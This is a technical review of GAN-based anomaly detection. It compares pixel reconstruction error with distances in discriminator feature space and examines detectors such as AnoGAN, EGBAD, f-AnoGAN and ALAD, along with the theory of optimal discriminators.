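*PAEDID* (2022), a method for outlining defects, attributes noisy residual maps to models that cannot reconstruct the background accurately enough, since any mismatch adds to the score. Meissen and colleagues note that a normal pixel outranks an anomalous one whenever its reconstruction error is larger than the difference between the anomaly and the reconstructed healthy tissue. In their scans, with intensities from 0 to 1, the residual performed badly for anomalies between about 0.2 and 0.6, where most brain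 tissue lies. It did well on brighter anomalies because few normal pixels are that bright. In an earlier study, they used the histogram-equalised scan itself as the anomaly map, without any reconstruction, and outperformed most competing methods on several brain benchmarks. Much of the apparent success of pixel residuals in that field may therefore come from finding bright spots. Meissen and colleagues worked with artificial anomalies in greyscale images and suspect that the problem is less severe in colour.

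Other researchers try to keep the background from affecting the anomaly score. *Y-GAN* (Ivanovska and Štruc) encodes background, noise and illumination in a separate latent vector from the content that characterises normal images. Background can also be a problem when the residual does not come from a reconstruction, so the defect detector *FATE* (2026) uses a learned foreground mask to reduce the residuals of background patches.

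### Blurry outputs and blank inputs

When a model lacks the information to reproduce a detail, it can lower its expected squared error by averaging the possibilities. Suppose the available information shows that the strip has stripes but not whether black or white comes first. If the model picks an order at random, the sum of squared errors is 0 half the time and 8 half the time, an average of 4. If it returns grey, the sum is always 2. The expected L1 error is 4 for both strategies, so L1 neither rewards nor penalises the grey strip in this case. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) describes the same effect in models that predict the next frames of a video, where averaging the plausible futures gives a low error and a blurred picture.

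Larsen and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a distribution over latent vectors, on photographs of faces aligned by facial landmarks. With a pixel loss, the centre of each face came out sharp, but the image blurred towards the edges, where pixels no longer corresponded from one photograph to the next. Measuring the error in a discriminator's features gave sharper edges but added noisy artefacts. When they scored their combined autoencoder and GAN by a pixel-based likelihood on CIFAR-10, it did far worse than a plain variational autoencoder, although it had produced sharper images of faces. Pixel distance thus puts GANs at a particular disadvantage, because their errors tend to be sharp details in the wrong place.

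Pixel distance can also give low scores to anomalies that are easy to reconstruct. If stripes are normal, a model that returns the local average of its input turns each normal strip grey, which gives the strip an L2 score of 1.41. A blank grey strip, which is an anomaly here, comes back unchanged and scores 0. *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators* (Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy, 2019) identifies this bias towards simple points as intrinsic to reconstruction error.

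The bias does no harm if anomalies are more complicated than normal data. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025) scores diffraction images by plain MSE and suggests that the score works because anomalies add complexity that the autoencoder cannot learn. In preliminary experiments, the errors fell into two clusters, so the researchers could convert each error into a probability that the image was normal.

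### What pixel distance does well

Pixel distance takes little compute and needs no training. Wang and Bovik count one multiplication and two additions per pixel for MSE. The saving matters less for a GAN detector, which already has a discriminator, than for one that would have to load a large pretrained network. Pixel distance is zero only if the two images are identical, whereas a feature distance can be zero for images that differ. Larsen and colleagues suspected that this had happened when some of their reconstructions had noisy blue patterns that their discriminator's features apparently did not penalise.

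A pixel residual is also a map of the anomaly, as in AnoGAN. *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) uses the map |x − x̂| to locate lesions at the full resolution of the scan. Features from deeper layers are coarser. Larsen and colleagues took theirs from a layer that reduces a 64 by 64 image to an 8 by 8 grid. *Proximally Sensitive Error for Anomaly Detection and Feature Learning* (2022) keeps the pixel residual but emphasises errors that lie close together, on the hypothesis that these are more meaningful than scattered ones.

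Finally, pixel error includes faint changes in intensity that features may discard. If every pixel of the striped strip becomes 0.1 brighter, the L2 distance is 0.28, but the differences between neighbouring pixels do not change. Learned features can miss changes too. *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (2020) reports that deep networks match the content of images well but underestimate how much graphical artefacts disturb a viewer. It attributes this to the networks' original training for object recognition, which rewards insensitivity to distortions.

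Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, found a trade-off of this kind when they trained six models on nearly 3,000 healthy scans for each of two types of MRI. Reconstruction-based methods outlined lesions best overall, while feature-based methods consistently struggled with small lesions. On scans from unfamiliar scanners, most reconstruction-based methods got significantly worse at outlining large lesions, but most feature-based methods hardly changed. The six models differ in much more than how they measure error, so the results are only suggestive about pixels and features. They do fit the mechanism, because a measure that picks up faint changes in tissue will also pick up faint differences between scanners.

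### Why tables are different

Most of the case against pixel distance depends on the spatial structure of images, which tables lack. Ignoring the order of the values is a mistake for a photograph but correct for a KDD99 record, whose 41 fields could be listed in any order. Unlike an image, a record also loses its meaning when shifted by one position, because its values end up in the wrong columns. Comparing a record with its reconstruction column by column is therefore reasonable.

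Raw-input distance can weight the columns of a table unevenly. *ARES* (2022) shows that squared error is equivalent to a likelihood that assumes the errors in every coordinate are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1. Pixels share a scale, but table columns may not. If one column holds a heart rate in beats per minute and another a proportion between 0 and 1, an error of 5 beats adds 25 to the sum of squares, while an error of 0.5 in the proportion, half its range, adds only 0.25. Zenati and colleagues fed the 274 columns of the Arrhythmia data to their models raw. For KDD99, they turned each of the seven categorical fields into a set of 0/1 columns, so mistaking one category for another adds 2 to the L1 distance, however similar the two categories are.

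A discriminator might learn better weights for the columns' errors, but dividing each column's error by its typical size on normal data might also improve the weighting. If a feature distance does better on these tables, as it did in ALAD's own tests, tolerance of small displacements cannot be the reason.

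## Why not use the discriminator's output as the anomaly score?

A GAN detector could score anomalies without a reconstruction. The discriminator already estimates how real an input looks, so 1 − D(x) can serve as the anomaly score, and computing it takes one pass through one network. Detectors that use this output usually combine it with a reconstruction. *SAGEGAN* (2026), which separates malware from benign samples, computes its score by subtracting the discriminator's logit for an image from the L1 distance between the image and its reconstruction.

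Zenati and colleagues decided against using the discriminator's output as the anomaly score in ALAD. They argue that after ideal training a discriminator can only guess whether a sample is real or generated. They base this on a derivation in the original GAN paper.

### The optimal discriminator

Let p(x) be the density of normal data and p_G(x) the density of generated data. For a fixed generator, the discriminator's training objective is

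∫ [p(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

Goodfellow and colleagues allow D to be any function, so its value at one point does not restrict its value at another, and one can maximise the bracket separately at each x. With a = p(x), b = p_G(x) and y = D(x), the bracket is a log y + b log(1 − y). Its derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p_G(x))

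D* is 0.75 where normal data are three times as dense as generated data, and 0 where only the generator produces data. If the generator is perfect, p_G equals p, and D* is 1/2 wherever data can occur. The objective is then log ½ + log ½, or about −1.39, which Goodfellow and colleagues prove is the lowest value any generator can achieve against an optimal discriminator.

The same formula applies to D_xx, the discriminator ALAD uses for its score, with densities of pairs in place of densities of images. At the optimum that Li and colleagues describe, every reconstruction equals its input, so the pairs (x, x) and (x, x̂) are identical and the best possible output is 1/2 for both. Zenati and colleagues conclude that the output would be a random prediction and useless as a score.

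Wang, Zhang and Liu (2018), in *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe how an ordinary discriminator's ability to detect anomalies changes during training. Early in training, the generator's outputs are close to random noise, and the discriminator learns a loose boundary far from the normal data. As the outputs improve, the boundary tightens and the discriminator gets better at detecting anomalies. Late in training, its output approaches 1/2 and it gets worse at detecting them.

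### Gaps in the equilibrium argument

The argument applies only to normal data, so it covers less than Zenati and colleagues suggest. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 on all normal data can still detect anomalies if it gives them a different value. Where both densities are zero, the formula for D* gives 0/0, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. For a GAN trained on cats, a photograph of a truck is such a point. A real network still outputs some number for the truck, which depends on its architecture, initial weights and training. If it gave every truck 0.1 and every cat 0.5, its AUROC would be 1, an outcome the theory neither predicts nor rules out.

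The argument does hold for anomalies that the distribution of normal data produces occasionally, such as a cat in a very rare pose. The data density and the generator's density are both small there, but a perfect generator makes them equal, so D* is 1/2, as for any other cat.

The objective does not constrain D_xx's output on anomalies either. At equilibrium, every training pair consists of two identical images, so the objective does not cover an anomaly paired with its poor reconstruction.

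The argument also depends on reconstructions being exact. Suppose an image is a single pixel and the model reconstructs 0.40 as 0.41. D_xx then has to distinguish (0.40, 0.40) from (0.40, 0.41). An ideal discriminator can do this by checking whether the two numbers are equal, so it outputs 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The same holds for every input that the model reconstructs with any error. The ideal output for a reconstruction therefore stays at 0 until the reconstructions are exact, instead of drifting towards 1/2 as they improve.

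Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that if real and generated data occupy separate, bounded regions, some smooth discriminator distinguishes them with perfect accuracy. They extend this to data that lie on thin surfaces in the space of all images, even if the surfaces cross. A generator that turns 100 latent numbers into 3,072 pixel values can only produce images on such a surface. To test how close a generator comes to equilibrium in practice, they trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero in all three cases, even though the images were remarkably good after 25 passes. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps.

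An ideal D_xx would be a bad anomaly score because it would reject any inexact reconstruction, which is the opposite of the reason Zenati and colleagues give. It would output 0 for a normal input of 0.40 reconstructed as 0.41, and a network that checks for equality would also output 0 for an anomaly of 0.40 reconstructed as 0.90. A less than ideal discriminator could be more useful if its output changed gradually, because (0.40, 0.41) would then score almost as high as (0.40, 0.40), and (0.40, 0.90) would score much lower.

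Real discriminators are less than ideal in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues do not train D to completion in every round, because that would take too much computation and lead to overfitting. In ALAD's tests, the output of D_xx performed close to chance on SVHN, which either explanation would predict. On KDD99, however, it performed almost as well as the feature distance, which a discriminator that was guessing could not have done.

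The equilibrium argument does not show that features are better. ALAD's features come from the same training as the discriminator's output, and once reconstructions are perfect, nothing in the objective rewards keeping the features informative. They might preserve a difference that the logit has lost, but only experiments can show whether they do.

The two scores differ both in the layer they use and in whether they compare against (x, x), and Zenati and colleagues do not separate these differences. The feature score compares the features of (x, x̂) with those of (x, x), so it is exactly zero for a perfect reconstruction, whatever the network computes. The output score uses only D_xx(x, x̂). They did not test the difference between the outputs for (x, x) and (x, x̂), which would also be zero for a perfect reconstruction.

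### Fakes are not anomalies

Haloui and colleagues also object that the discriminator learns to recognise one alternative to normal data, the output of its own generator, so it should detect only anomalies that resemble that output. They quote Ian Goodfellow's warning that the discriminator is "not a generalized detector of weird things". Škvára and colleagues call this the common critique of discriminator scores.

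The problem may get worse as the generator improves. Late in training, a GAN trained on cats produces images that mostly look like cats, so the discriminator has to rely on small artefacts to tell them from real photographs. A real photograph of a truck has no such artefacts, so the discriminator may well rate it as real.

Haloui and colleagues tested the discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN, often called the critic, on two datasets. The first was 100,000 points in the plane, in seven clusters around a circle. They treated the range of the critic's outputs on the training data as acceptable, and any point whose output fell outside that range as a possible anomaly. They judged that the critic might be useful on this dataset. They then trained a convolutional Wasserstein GAN on the digits 1 to 9, and the critic failed to separate zeros from the other digits. They suspect the cause is the number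 of dimensions, since a digit has 784 pixels and a point in the plane has two coordinates.

That explanation is compatible with the second objection. In two dimensions, the generator still placed some points outside the clusters, and a fairly small number of such points can cover much of the space around the clusters. In 784 dimensions, stray images cover almost none of the ways an image can be abnormal. The digits are a fair test of the objection because the generator's reconstructions did distinguish most of the zeros.

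One remedy is to keep the generator from matching the normal data too closely. Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the generator's objective that grows with the likelihood the generator assigns to normal data. In practice, a second network finds a latent vector z for which G(z) is close to a normal input x, and the penalty pushes G(z) away from x. On simple two-dimensional shapes, the penalised generator placed many points in a narrow band around the normal data instead of on it.

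The method, called MinLGAN, uses the discriminator's output as the anomaly score. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal, its mean AUROC was 0.657, against 0.647 for the same GAN without the penalty that keeps the generator imperfect and 0.615 for an autoencoder scored by its reconstruction error. The penalty helped in seven classes and hurt in three. The discriminator's output is therefore better than chance, but the penalty makes little difference. The experiments used a small holdout set to choose when to stop training, and recorded each run's best result on that set. Computing AUROC requires labelled anomalies, so these figures assume that some are already available.

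MO-GAAL also uses the discriminator's output to detect anomalies, but has several generators with different objectives. According to *adVAE* (2019), MO-GAAL stops training the generators before they converge. Škvára and colleagues found that it performed poorly on their 40 tabular datasets and could not explain why.

### The output as a distance from training data

Han, Chen and Liu (2021), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, defend the discriminator against both objections. They observe that trained discriminators do give high values to training data and low values to data far from it. They say the equilibrium argument conflicts with this observation because it assumes that the discriminator compares two complete distributions, when in practice it has only a finite list of training points x₁, …, x_N.

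Their analysis is for a Wasserstein GAN. Its critic D can output any real number and maximises the mean of D over the training points minus the mean of D over generated points. D must also be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its outputs for two inputs cannot differ by more than the distance between those inputs. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2019) shows that without such a constraint, the discriminator's gradient often gives the generator no useful guidance. It also shows that in a family of GANs with the constraint, there is exactly one optimal discriminator.

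Theorem 1 of Han and colleagues concerns the generator's support S, the set of points that the generator can produce. If the generator has positive density throughout S, the optimal critic satisfies

D*(x) = max over i of [D*(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖] for every x in S

Suppose the data are single numbers, with training points at 0 and 10 where the critic's values are 2 and 3. For a generated point at 4, D* is the larger of 2 − 4 = −2 and 3 − 6 = −3, which is −2. For a generated point at 1, D* is 1. The graph of D* over S has a peak at each training point and falls in a straight line on either side.

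The proof has three steps.

1. Generated points count negatively in the objective, so the optimal critic should be as low as possible on S.
2. The Lipschitz condition sets a limit. D(x) cannot be lower than D(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖ for any training point, so it cannot be lower than the largest of these values.
3. By the triangle inequality, the function made of these lower limits is itself 1-Lipschitz. The critic can therefore reach the limit at all points of S at once.

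If the theorem described trained networks, −D(x) would be a reasonable anomaly score, because it increases with distance from the training data. The relation is not exact, since the peaks have different heights. In the example, a generated point at 11.5 would score 1.5, higher than the point at 1, although the point at 1 is further from its nearest training point.

A larger limitation of the theorem is that it covers only S, which is the same gap as in the equilibrium argument. Han and colleagues state that the critic's values outside S and the training points do not affect the objective. Suppose that 4 is an anomaly and the generator never produces anything near it. The Lipschitz condition and the two training points then only keep D(4) between −2 and 6, so the critic could score the anomaly higher than either training point. A better generator has a support closer to the normal data, so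 fewer anomalies fall inside it.

Han and colleagues reply that generators also produce faulty samples, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, which serve as training examples of anomalies. This is plausible for anomalies that resemble the faults, but the critic learns much less about handbags from malformed shirts.

The theorem also does not specify which distance ‖x − xᵢ‖ is. If it is the Euclidean distance between images, the critic's output is close to a pixel distance to the nearest training image and has the same weaknesses. Han and colleagues argue that a discriminator implicitly defines a distance, but say it is hard to find out which one in practice. For a training image xᵢ and a close reconstruction x̂, the theorem implies that D*(xᵢ) − D*(x̂) equals the distance between them, so the adversarial loss acts as a reconstruction loss.

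Trained critics may also be far from optimal. *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) reports that the optimal discriminator is almost impossible to reach on a full set of real images, so its experiments used small subsets. With ten real images and ten noise images, penalising the largest gradient produced the optimal discriminator. The more usual gradient penalty, which f-AnoGAN uses, did not clearly do so. Spectral normalisation, which ALAD uses, failed to reach the optimum even for two-dimensional points. Han and colleagues apply their theorem directly to f-AnoGAN, but only suggest that a similar principle should hold for other GANs.

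### Hidden vectors and ensembles

Han and colleagues' experiments do not test the discriminator's output on its own. Most of their detectors use the score

A(x) = L_r(x) + β L_d(x)

where L_r is the pixel distance between x and x̂, and L_d is the distance between their features in the discriminator's last hidden layer. Their argument for L_d starts from the output. An anomaly's reconstruction tends to look normal, so the discriminator should give the two very different values, and this requires their features to differ as well.

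They then examined these features, which they call hidden vectors, for a single GAN and for an ensemble. The ensemble has three generators and three discriminators, and each training step updates one randomly chosen pair. The final score is the average over all nine pairs. In the single GAN, the features of normal training data differed from those of normal test data, a sign of overfitting, and the features of normal test data were indistinguishable from those of anomalies. In the ensemble, normal training and test data had similar features, the features of anomalies were far from both, and reconstructions of anomalies were close to normal data.

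The result for the single GAN is discouraging for ordinary detectors, most of which have just one generator and one discriminator for images. It also fits the theorem, in which the optimal critic peaks at the training points. A new normal image is not one of those points, so the critic may score it lower than the training images.

Han and colleagues also varied β. Detection improved as β increased, and the ensemble gained more than the single model, so they conclude that the ensemble mainly improves the feature term. β does not directly measure the feature term's influence, because the two terms add up different numbers of errors. Their appendix gives β for f-AnoGAN as 9 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on KDD99. On CIFAR-10, L_r covers 3,072 pixel values and L_d only 32 features, so if all errors were equal, the feature term would make up about 9% of the score. On KDD99, with 122 columns and 16 features,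 it would make up about 84%.

Unlike ALAD's experiments, the main experiments held out one class as the anomaly, but for the retinal scans, three disease classes together were the anomaly. The table gives mean AUROC for single models and ensembles. GANomaly compares the latent vectors of an input and its reconstruction, and Skip-GANomaly adds direct connections between the encoder and the generator.

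| Detector | Digits, single | Digits, ensemble | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, ensemble | Retinal scans, single | Retinal scans, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.611 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.800 |
| EGBAD | 0.496 | 0.525 | 0.462 | 0.538 | 0.610 | 0.705 |
| GANomaly | 0.768 | 0.830 | 0.620 | 0.714 | 0.637 | 0.741 |
| Skip-GANomaly | not tested | not tested | 0.731 | 0.868 | 0.766 | 0.869 |

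The single-model averages for f-AnoGAN and GANomaly on digits are recalculated from the ten individual results, because the averages printed in the paper, 0.799 and 0.673, do not match those results. The error makes GANomaly's gain look more than twice as large as it was.

Ensembles raised the average in every comparison. On KDD99, F1 also rose, from 0.960 to 0.979 for f-AnoGAN and from 0.939 to 0.966 for EGBAD. Results for individual classes were less consistent. With birds as the anomaly, Skip-GANomaly's score rose from 0.448 to 0.998, but with frogs it fell from 0.931 to 0.764. Many of the single-model results came from the original papers, so differences in implementation may account for part of the gains.

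These gains are weak evidence for the theorem. GANomaly's score, as Han and colleagues define it, contains no discriminator term, yet the ensemble improved GANomaly about as much as it improved f-AnoGAN. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from better reconstructions or averaging.

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by averaging the logits of several independently trained MinLGAN discriminators, which raised the mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.657 to 0.679. Rescaling each discriminator's logits to a common range first, so that none dominated the mean, raised the AUROC to 0.687. The results levelled off at about ten discriminators without rescaling and five with it. Isolation forest, an older method that scores a point by how few random splits it takes to isolate it, reached 0.641 on the same tasks.

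## How is reconstruction error measured in the discriminator's feature space?

A feature distance measures the difference between the activations that an input and its reconstruction produce in an intermediate layer of a network. In a GAN detector, that network is usually the discriminator, which GAN training already produces. The idea comes from feature matching, a technique for training generators.

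### Feature matching

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) introduced feature matching in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* to make GAN training more stable. An ordinary generator tries to raise the discriminator's output on its images, and can overtrain against the current discriminator. With feature matching, it minimises this quantity instead:

‖E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]‖₂²

Here f(x) is the list of activations in an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The first average is over real data and the second is over random latent vectors. In practice, both are estimated from batches. The discriminator trains as usual. Salimans and colleagues consider its features a natural choice because the discriminator is trained to find those that best separate real data from the generator's current output. They give no guarantee that the generator will match the real distribution. The technique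 is still used, for example in *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026), a paper on a method for designing thin curved structures.

Feature matching produced less realistic images than a rival technique that gives the discriminator several images at once. Its handwritten digits were easy to tell from real ones, while human annotators judging the rival technique's digits were right only 52.4% of the time. But when Salimans and colleagues turned the discriminator into a digit classifier using a small number of labels, feature matching worked very well and the rival technique did not work at all. This suggests that a discriminator can learn useful features even when its generator is mediocre. The result supports anomaly detection only indirectly, because that discriminator was also trained on class labels, which the detectors don't have.

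Matching averages does not ensure a match for any single image. Suppose two real images have the features (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). A generator whose images all have the features (1, 1) reaches a loss of zero without reproducing either. A detector judges one input at a time, so it has to compare each input with its own reconstruction.

Larsen and colleagues had already used a comparison of discriminator features as a training loss for their combined autoencoder and GAN. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs* (2017) also trains with this kind of loss, comparing each synthesised image with its real counterpart in several discriminator layers. The GAN detectors make the comparison at test time and use the result as an anomaly score.

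### AnoGAN: features in the search and the score

AnoGAN adapted its search from a method for filling in missing parts of photographs. That method also looked for a suitable latent vector, and it penalised a generated image if the discriminator's output rated the image as fake. Schlegl and colleagues replaced the penalty with a feature distance:

L_D(z) = Σ |f(x) − f(G(z))|

The sum runs over the activations of the discriminator's last convolutional layer. Together with the pixel term, the loss that guides the search is

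L(z) = 0.9 · Σ |x − G(z)| + 0.1 · Σ |f(x) − f(G(z))|

and its value after the last step is the anomaly score. Schlegl and colleagues argue that the discriminator's output is a hard decision about whether an image fits the normal data, while the features carry richer information. They left the GAN's own training objective alone, since Salimans and colleagues had found feature matching most helpful for classification and AnoGAN had no classes to learn.

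The stated purpose of the feature term, to keep the generated image among the normal images, fits the old penalty better than the new distance. The old penalty depended only on G(z), so it pushed every generated image towards what the discriminator classified as real. The new term pushes the features of G(z) towards those of x, so if x shows a diseased retina, the target is the features of a diseased retina. Standard feature matching would have used the average features of healthy patches as the target. AnoGAN's reconstructions stay healthy mostly because the generator has only learned to generate healthy tissue.

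### EGBAD: features of an image and its latent vector

EGBAD's discriminator takes an image and a latent vector together, so its features describe pairs. With x̂ = G(E(x)), its score is

A(x) = 0.9 · ‖x − x̂‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖f_D(x, E(x)) − f_D(x̂, E(x))‖₁

where f_D is the layer just before the logit. In the model for network connections, that layer has 128 units.

Both pairs contain the same latent vector, so any difference between their features comes from the images. The pair (x, E(x)) is the kind that the encoder supplies during training. The pair (x̂, E(x)) has the form of a generator pair because x̂ was generated from E(x). The discriminator was trained to tell these two kinds apart, which is a reason to expect its features to differ between the pairs when x̂ is a poor reconstruction of x.

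Zenati and colleagues also defined a version of the anomaly score that replaces the feature distance with −log D(x, E(x)). It needs the reconstruction only for the pixel term, and it runs the discriminator once instead of twice. On KDD99 it took 2.7 milliseconds per batch, compared with 5.3 for the feature version.

### f-AnoGAN: features in the encoder's training

f-AnoGAN kept AnoGAN's two-part comparison and replaced the slow search with an encoder. Balzategui, Eciolaza and Maestro-Watson (2021) describe the procedure in *Anomaly Detection and Automatic Labeling for Solar Cell Quality Inspection*, where they adapted it to find cracks in solar cells.

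1. Train a Wasserstein GAN on normal images.
2. Freeze the generator and the discriminator.
3. Train the encoder to minimise the following loss on normal images:

L(x) = (1/n) · ‖x − x̂‖₂² + (κ/n_d) · ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖₂²

Here n is the number of pixels, n_d is the number of features and κ is a weight, which Balzategui and colleagues kept at its original value of 1. The same expression, computed for a new image, is that image's anomaly score.

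Training the encoder therefore lowers the scores of normal training images directly. In contrast, EGBAD and ALAD compute the feature distance only after training, and nothing has explicitly made it small for normal data. *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data* (2019) follows similar reasoning with a different encoder loss. It trains the encoder jointly with the generator and compares the images G(z) and G(E(G(z))) instead of the latent vectors z and E(G(z)). The anomaly score depends partly on a distance between images, so the encoder should find the closest image.

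If the frozen generator cannot draw some normal images well, a better encoder cannot fix that. The original GAN seems to have been good, since two retina experts could not distinguish its images from real scans, according to *f-AnoGAN*. Balzategui and colleagues nevertheless let the generator continue learning, at a lower rate, during some of the encoder's training steps. They kept the discriminator frozen, so the feature space did not shift while the reconstructions improved. Their version found more defects, with every metric up by more than ten points for microcracks and for finger interruptions (breaks in the cell's thin metal contacts). But it also processed whole cells instead of small patches, so the gain may not come from training the generator. To outline the defects, they went back to the pixel difference |x − x̂|.

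Researchers still use f-AnoGAN as a baseline. Pan, Sonneck and colleagues (2025) included it in *AutoQC-Bench*, a test of detectors for faulty microscope images. Diffusion models, which reconstruct an image by removing noise added to it, did best.

### ALAD: features without a pixel term

ALAD has no pixel term in its score. It measures reconstruction error entirely in the features of D_xx, the discriminator that learned to distinguish an image paired with itself from an image paired with its reconstruction:

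A(x) = ‖f_xx(x, x) − f_xx(x, G(E(x)))‖₁

Here f_xx is again the layer before the logit. Zenati and colleagues set out the computation in five steps:

1. z̃ ← E(x). The encoder maps the input to a latent vector.
2. x̂ ← G(z̃). The generator turns the vector into a reconstruction.
3. f_δ ← f_xx(x, x̂). The discriminator receives the input with its reconstruction, and the program stores the features.
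4. f_α ← f_xx(x, x). The discriminator receives the input twice, which gives the features of a perfect reconstruction.
5. Return ‖f_δ − f_α‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.

The fourth step supplies a baseline. Features depend on an image's content as well as on how good its reconstruction is, and subtracting f_xx(x, x) leaves only the effect of replacing x with x̂. Zenati and colleagues credit feature matching as the inspiration, but their features come from a discriminator of pairs, which a standard GAN does not have. The generator and encoder train against that discriminator, but unlike in feature matching, their training objective does not include the distance between its features.

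For 32 by 32 colour images, D_xx receives 6,144 numbers, 3,072 from each image. Its two convolutional layers each halve the width and height, so the feature layer has 8 by 8 positions with 128 activations at each, or 8,192 features. The feature space therefore has more dimensions than the image. Each feature depends on a window of up to 13 by 13 pixels in both images, so a single feature can capture a difference in texture that no single pixel error can.

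A feature distance of this kind can equal a pixel distance. Because D_xx receives both images, its first layer can subtract one from the other. For a one-pixel image, suppose the features are max(0, x − x̂) and max(0, x̂ − x). An input of 0.40 reconstructed as 0.90 has the features (0, 0.5), and the baseline pair (0.40, 0.40) has (0, 0). The feature distance is 0.5, the same as the L1 pixel distance. Whether a trained D_xx learns more useful features depends on its training objective.

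Small displacements, the main weakness of pixel distance, are also a problem for ALAD. Training does little to make a discriminator that receives one image at a time sensitive to a one-pixel shift of an object, because the shifted image is just as realistic. ALAD's D_xx, however, is trained to distinguish (x, x) from (x, x̂), and a one-pixel shift is an excellent clue, so training rewards features that detect misalignment. These features may still react less strongly to a shift than to a wrong object, but the objective does not require it. The argument that images with similar visual features can be far apart in pixels is therefore more convincing for AnoGAN's discriminator than for ALAD's.

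### What the features add to the logit

Zenati and colleagues describe A(x) as capturing the discriminator's confidence that the model has encoded and reconstructed an input well. That description fits the logit better. The logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, w · f + b, so two inputs whose features differ by Δf have logits that differ by w · Δf. Taking absolute values gives a bound:

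|w · Δf| ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖Δf‖₁

where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. The bound and the small examples below do not come from the detector papers, but they follow directly from the formula for the logit.

For ALAD, the bound means that a small A(x) guarantees a logit close to the one for a perfect reconstruction. However, a close logit does not guarantee a small A(x). For example, if w = (1, −1) and b = 0, two inputs with the features (2, 1) and (5, 4) both have a logit of 1, so a score based on the logit cannot distinguish them. Their features differ by 3 at each position, which gives an L1 distance of 6.

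Extra sensitivity helps only if it picks up differences that separate anomalies from normal inputs. With the same weights, suppose that reconstructing a normal input changes its features by (3, 3), and reconstructing an anomaly changes them by (2, −2). The L1 distances are 6 and 4, so the feature distance scores the normal input as more anomalous. The logit changes by 0 and 4, which ranks the two inputs correctly. In this case, the discriminator has learned to ignore a shared rise in both features, but the feature distance still counts it as error.

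*MCGAN* (2024) notes that if the discriminator is a linear function of its features, a generator trained to match the discriminator's average output also matches the features, with larger weights on those that matter most for telling real from generated data. According to *MCGAN*, this weighting makes the matching more efficient. The weights could help or hurt anomaly detection. They reflect how reconstructions of normal data differ from the originals, and an anomaly may differ in some other way. The L1 distance is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which features an anomaly will change.

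The baseline (x, x), which only ALAD's feature score uses, can also change the ranking. Suppose an input has the features (3, 1) when paired with itself and (3, 2) when paired with an imperfect reconstruction. A second input has a perfect reconstruction, so its features are (1, 1) for both pairs. With w = (1, −1), the logits for the pairs with reconstructions are 1 and 0. A higher logit means that the pair looks more real, so the logit ranks the perfect reconstruction as worse. The feature distances, 1 and 0, rank the two correctly. The change in the logit from the baseline would too, because the logit falls from 2 to 1 for the first input and stays at 0 for the second, so the feature score's advantage in this example comes entirely from the baseline.

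Zenati and colleagues write the logit score as log D_xx(x, x̂), which is highest for the best reconstructions. An anomaly score should have the opposite sign, so they presumably used the negative in their experiments.

### Choosing a layer, a norm and a weight

The four detectors differ in several choices that their formulas can obscure.

| Detector | Features from | What it compares | Distance | Pixel term in the score |
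|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | Last convolutional layer of D | x with G(z) | L1 | Weight 0.9, against 0.1 for features |
| EGBAD | Layer before the logit of D | (x, E(x)) with (x̂, E(x)) | L1 | Weight 0.9, against 0.1 for features |
| f-AnoGAN | Intermediate layer of D | x with x̂ | Mean squared difference | Equal weight |
| ALAD | Layer before the logit of D_xx | (x, x) with (x, x̂) | L1 | None |

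Layers near the input respond to small patches and stay close to the pixels, while the last layers contain the features the discriminator uses to classify an image as real or generated. Most detectors measure the error in a single layer near the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs* uses several layers at once and divides each layer's error by its number of activations, so that a large layer does not dominate. A detector could do the same, but this would add weights that have to be chosen without any anomalies to tune them on.

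The norm affects which inputs rank highest. If one reconstruction changes four features by 1 each and another changes a single feature by 3, the L1 distance is larger for the first (4 against 3), but the L2 distance is larger for the second (3 against 2). *Quantum Force Sensing by Digital Twinning of Atomic Bose-Einstein Condensates* (2023), which uses an anomaly score to detect forces acting on a cloud of ultracold atoms, adds an L2 distance between images to a weighted L2 distance in the discriminator's last fully connected layer. *Prediction of cardiovascular events after carotid endarterectomy* keeps f-AnoGAN's mean squared errors and takes features from the second-to-last layer.

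AnoGAN's weight of 0.1 on the feature term came from earlier experiments on a face dataset, not from retinal scans, and EGBAD adopted the same value. As with β in Han and colleagues' score, the weight's effect also depends on the number of values in each term. AnoGAN's patches have 4,096 pixels, and the last convolutional layer of its discriminator should have 8,192 activations if it follows the standard design. If the individual errors were equal in size, the feature term would then make up about 18% of the score, not 10%. f-AnoGAN avoids this dependence by averaging over pixels and over features before adding the two terms.

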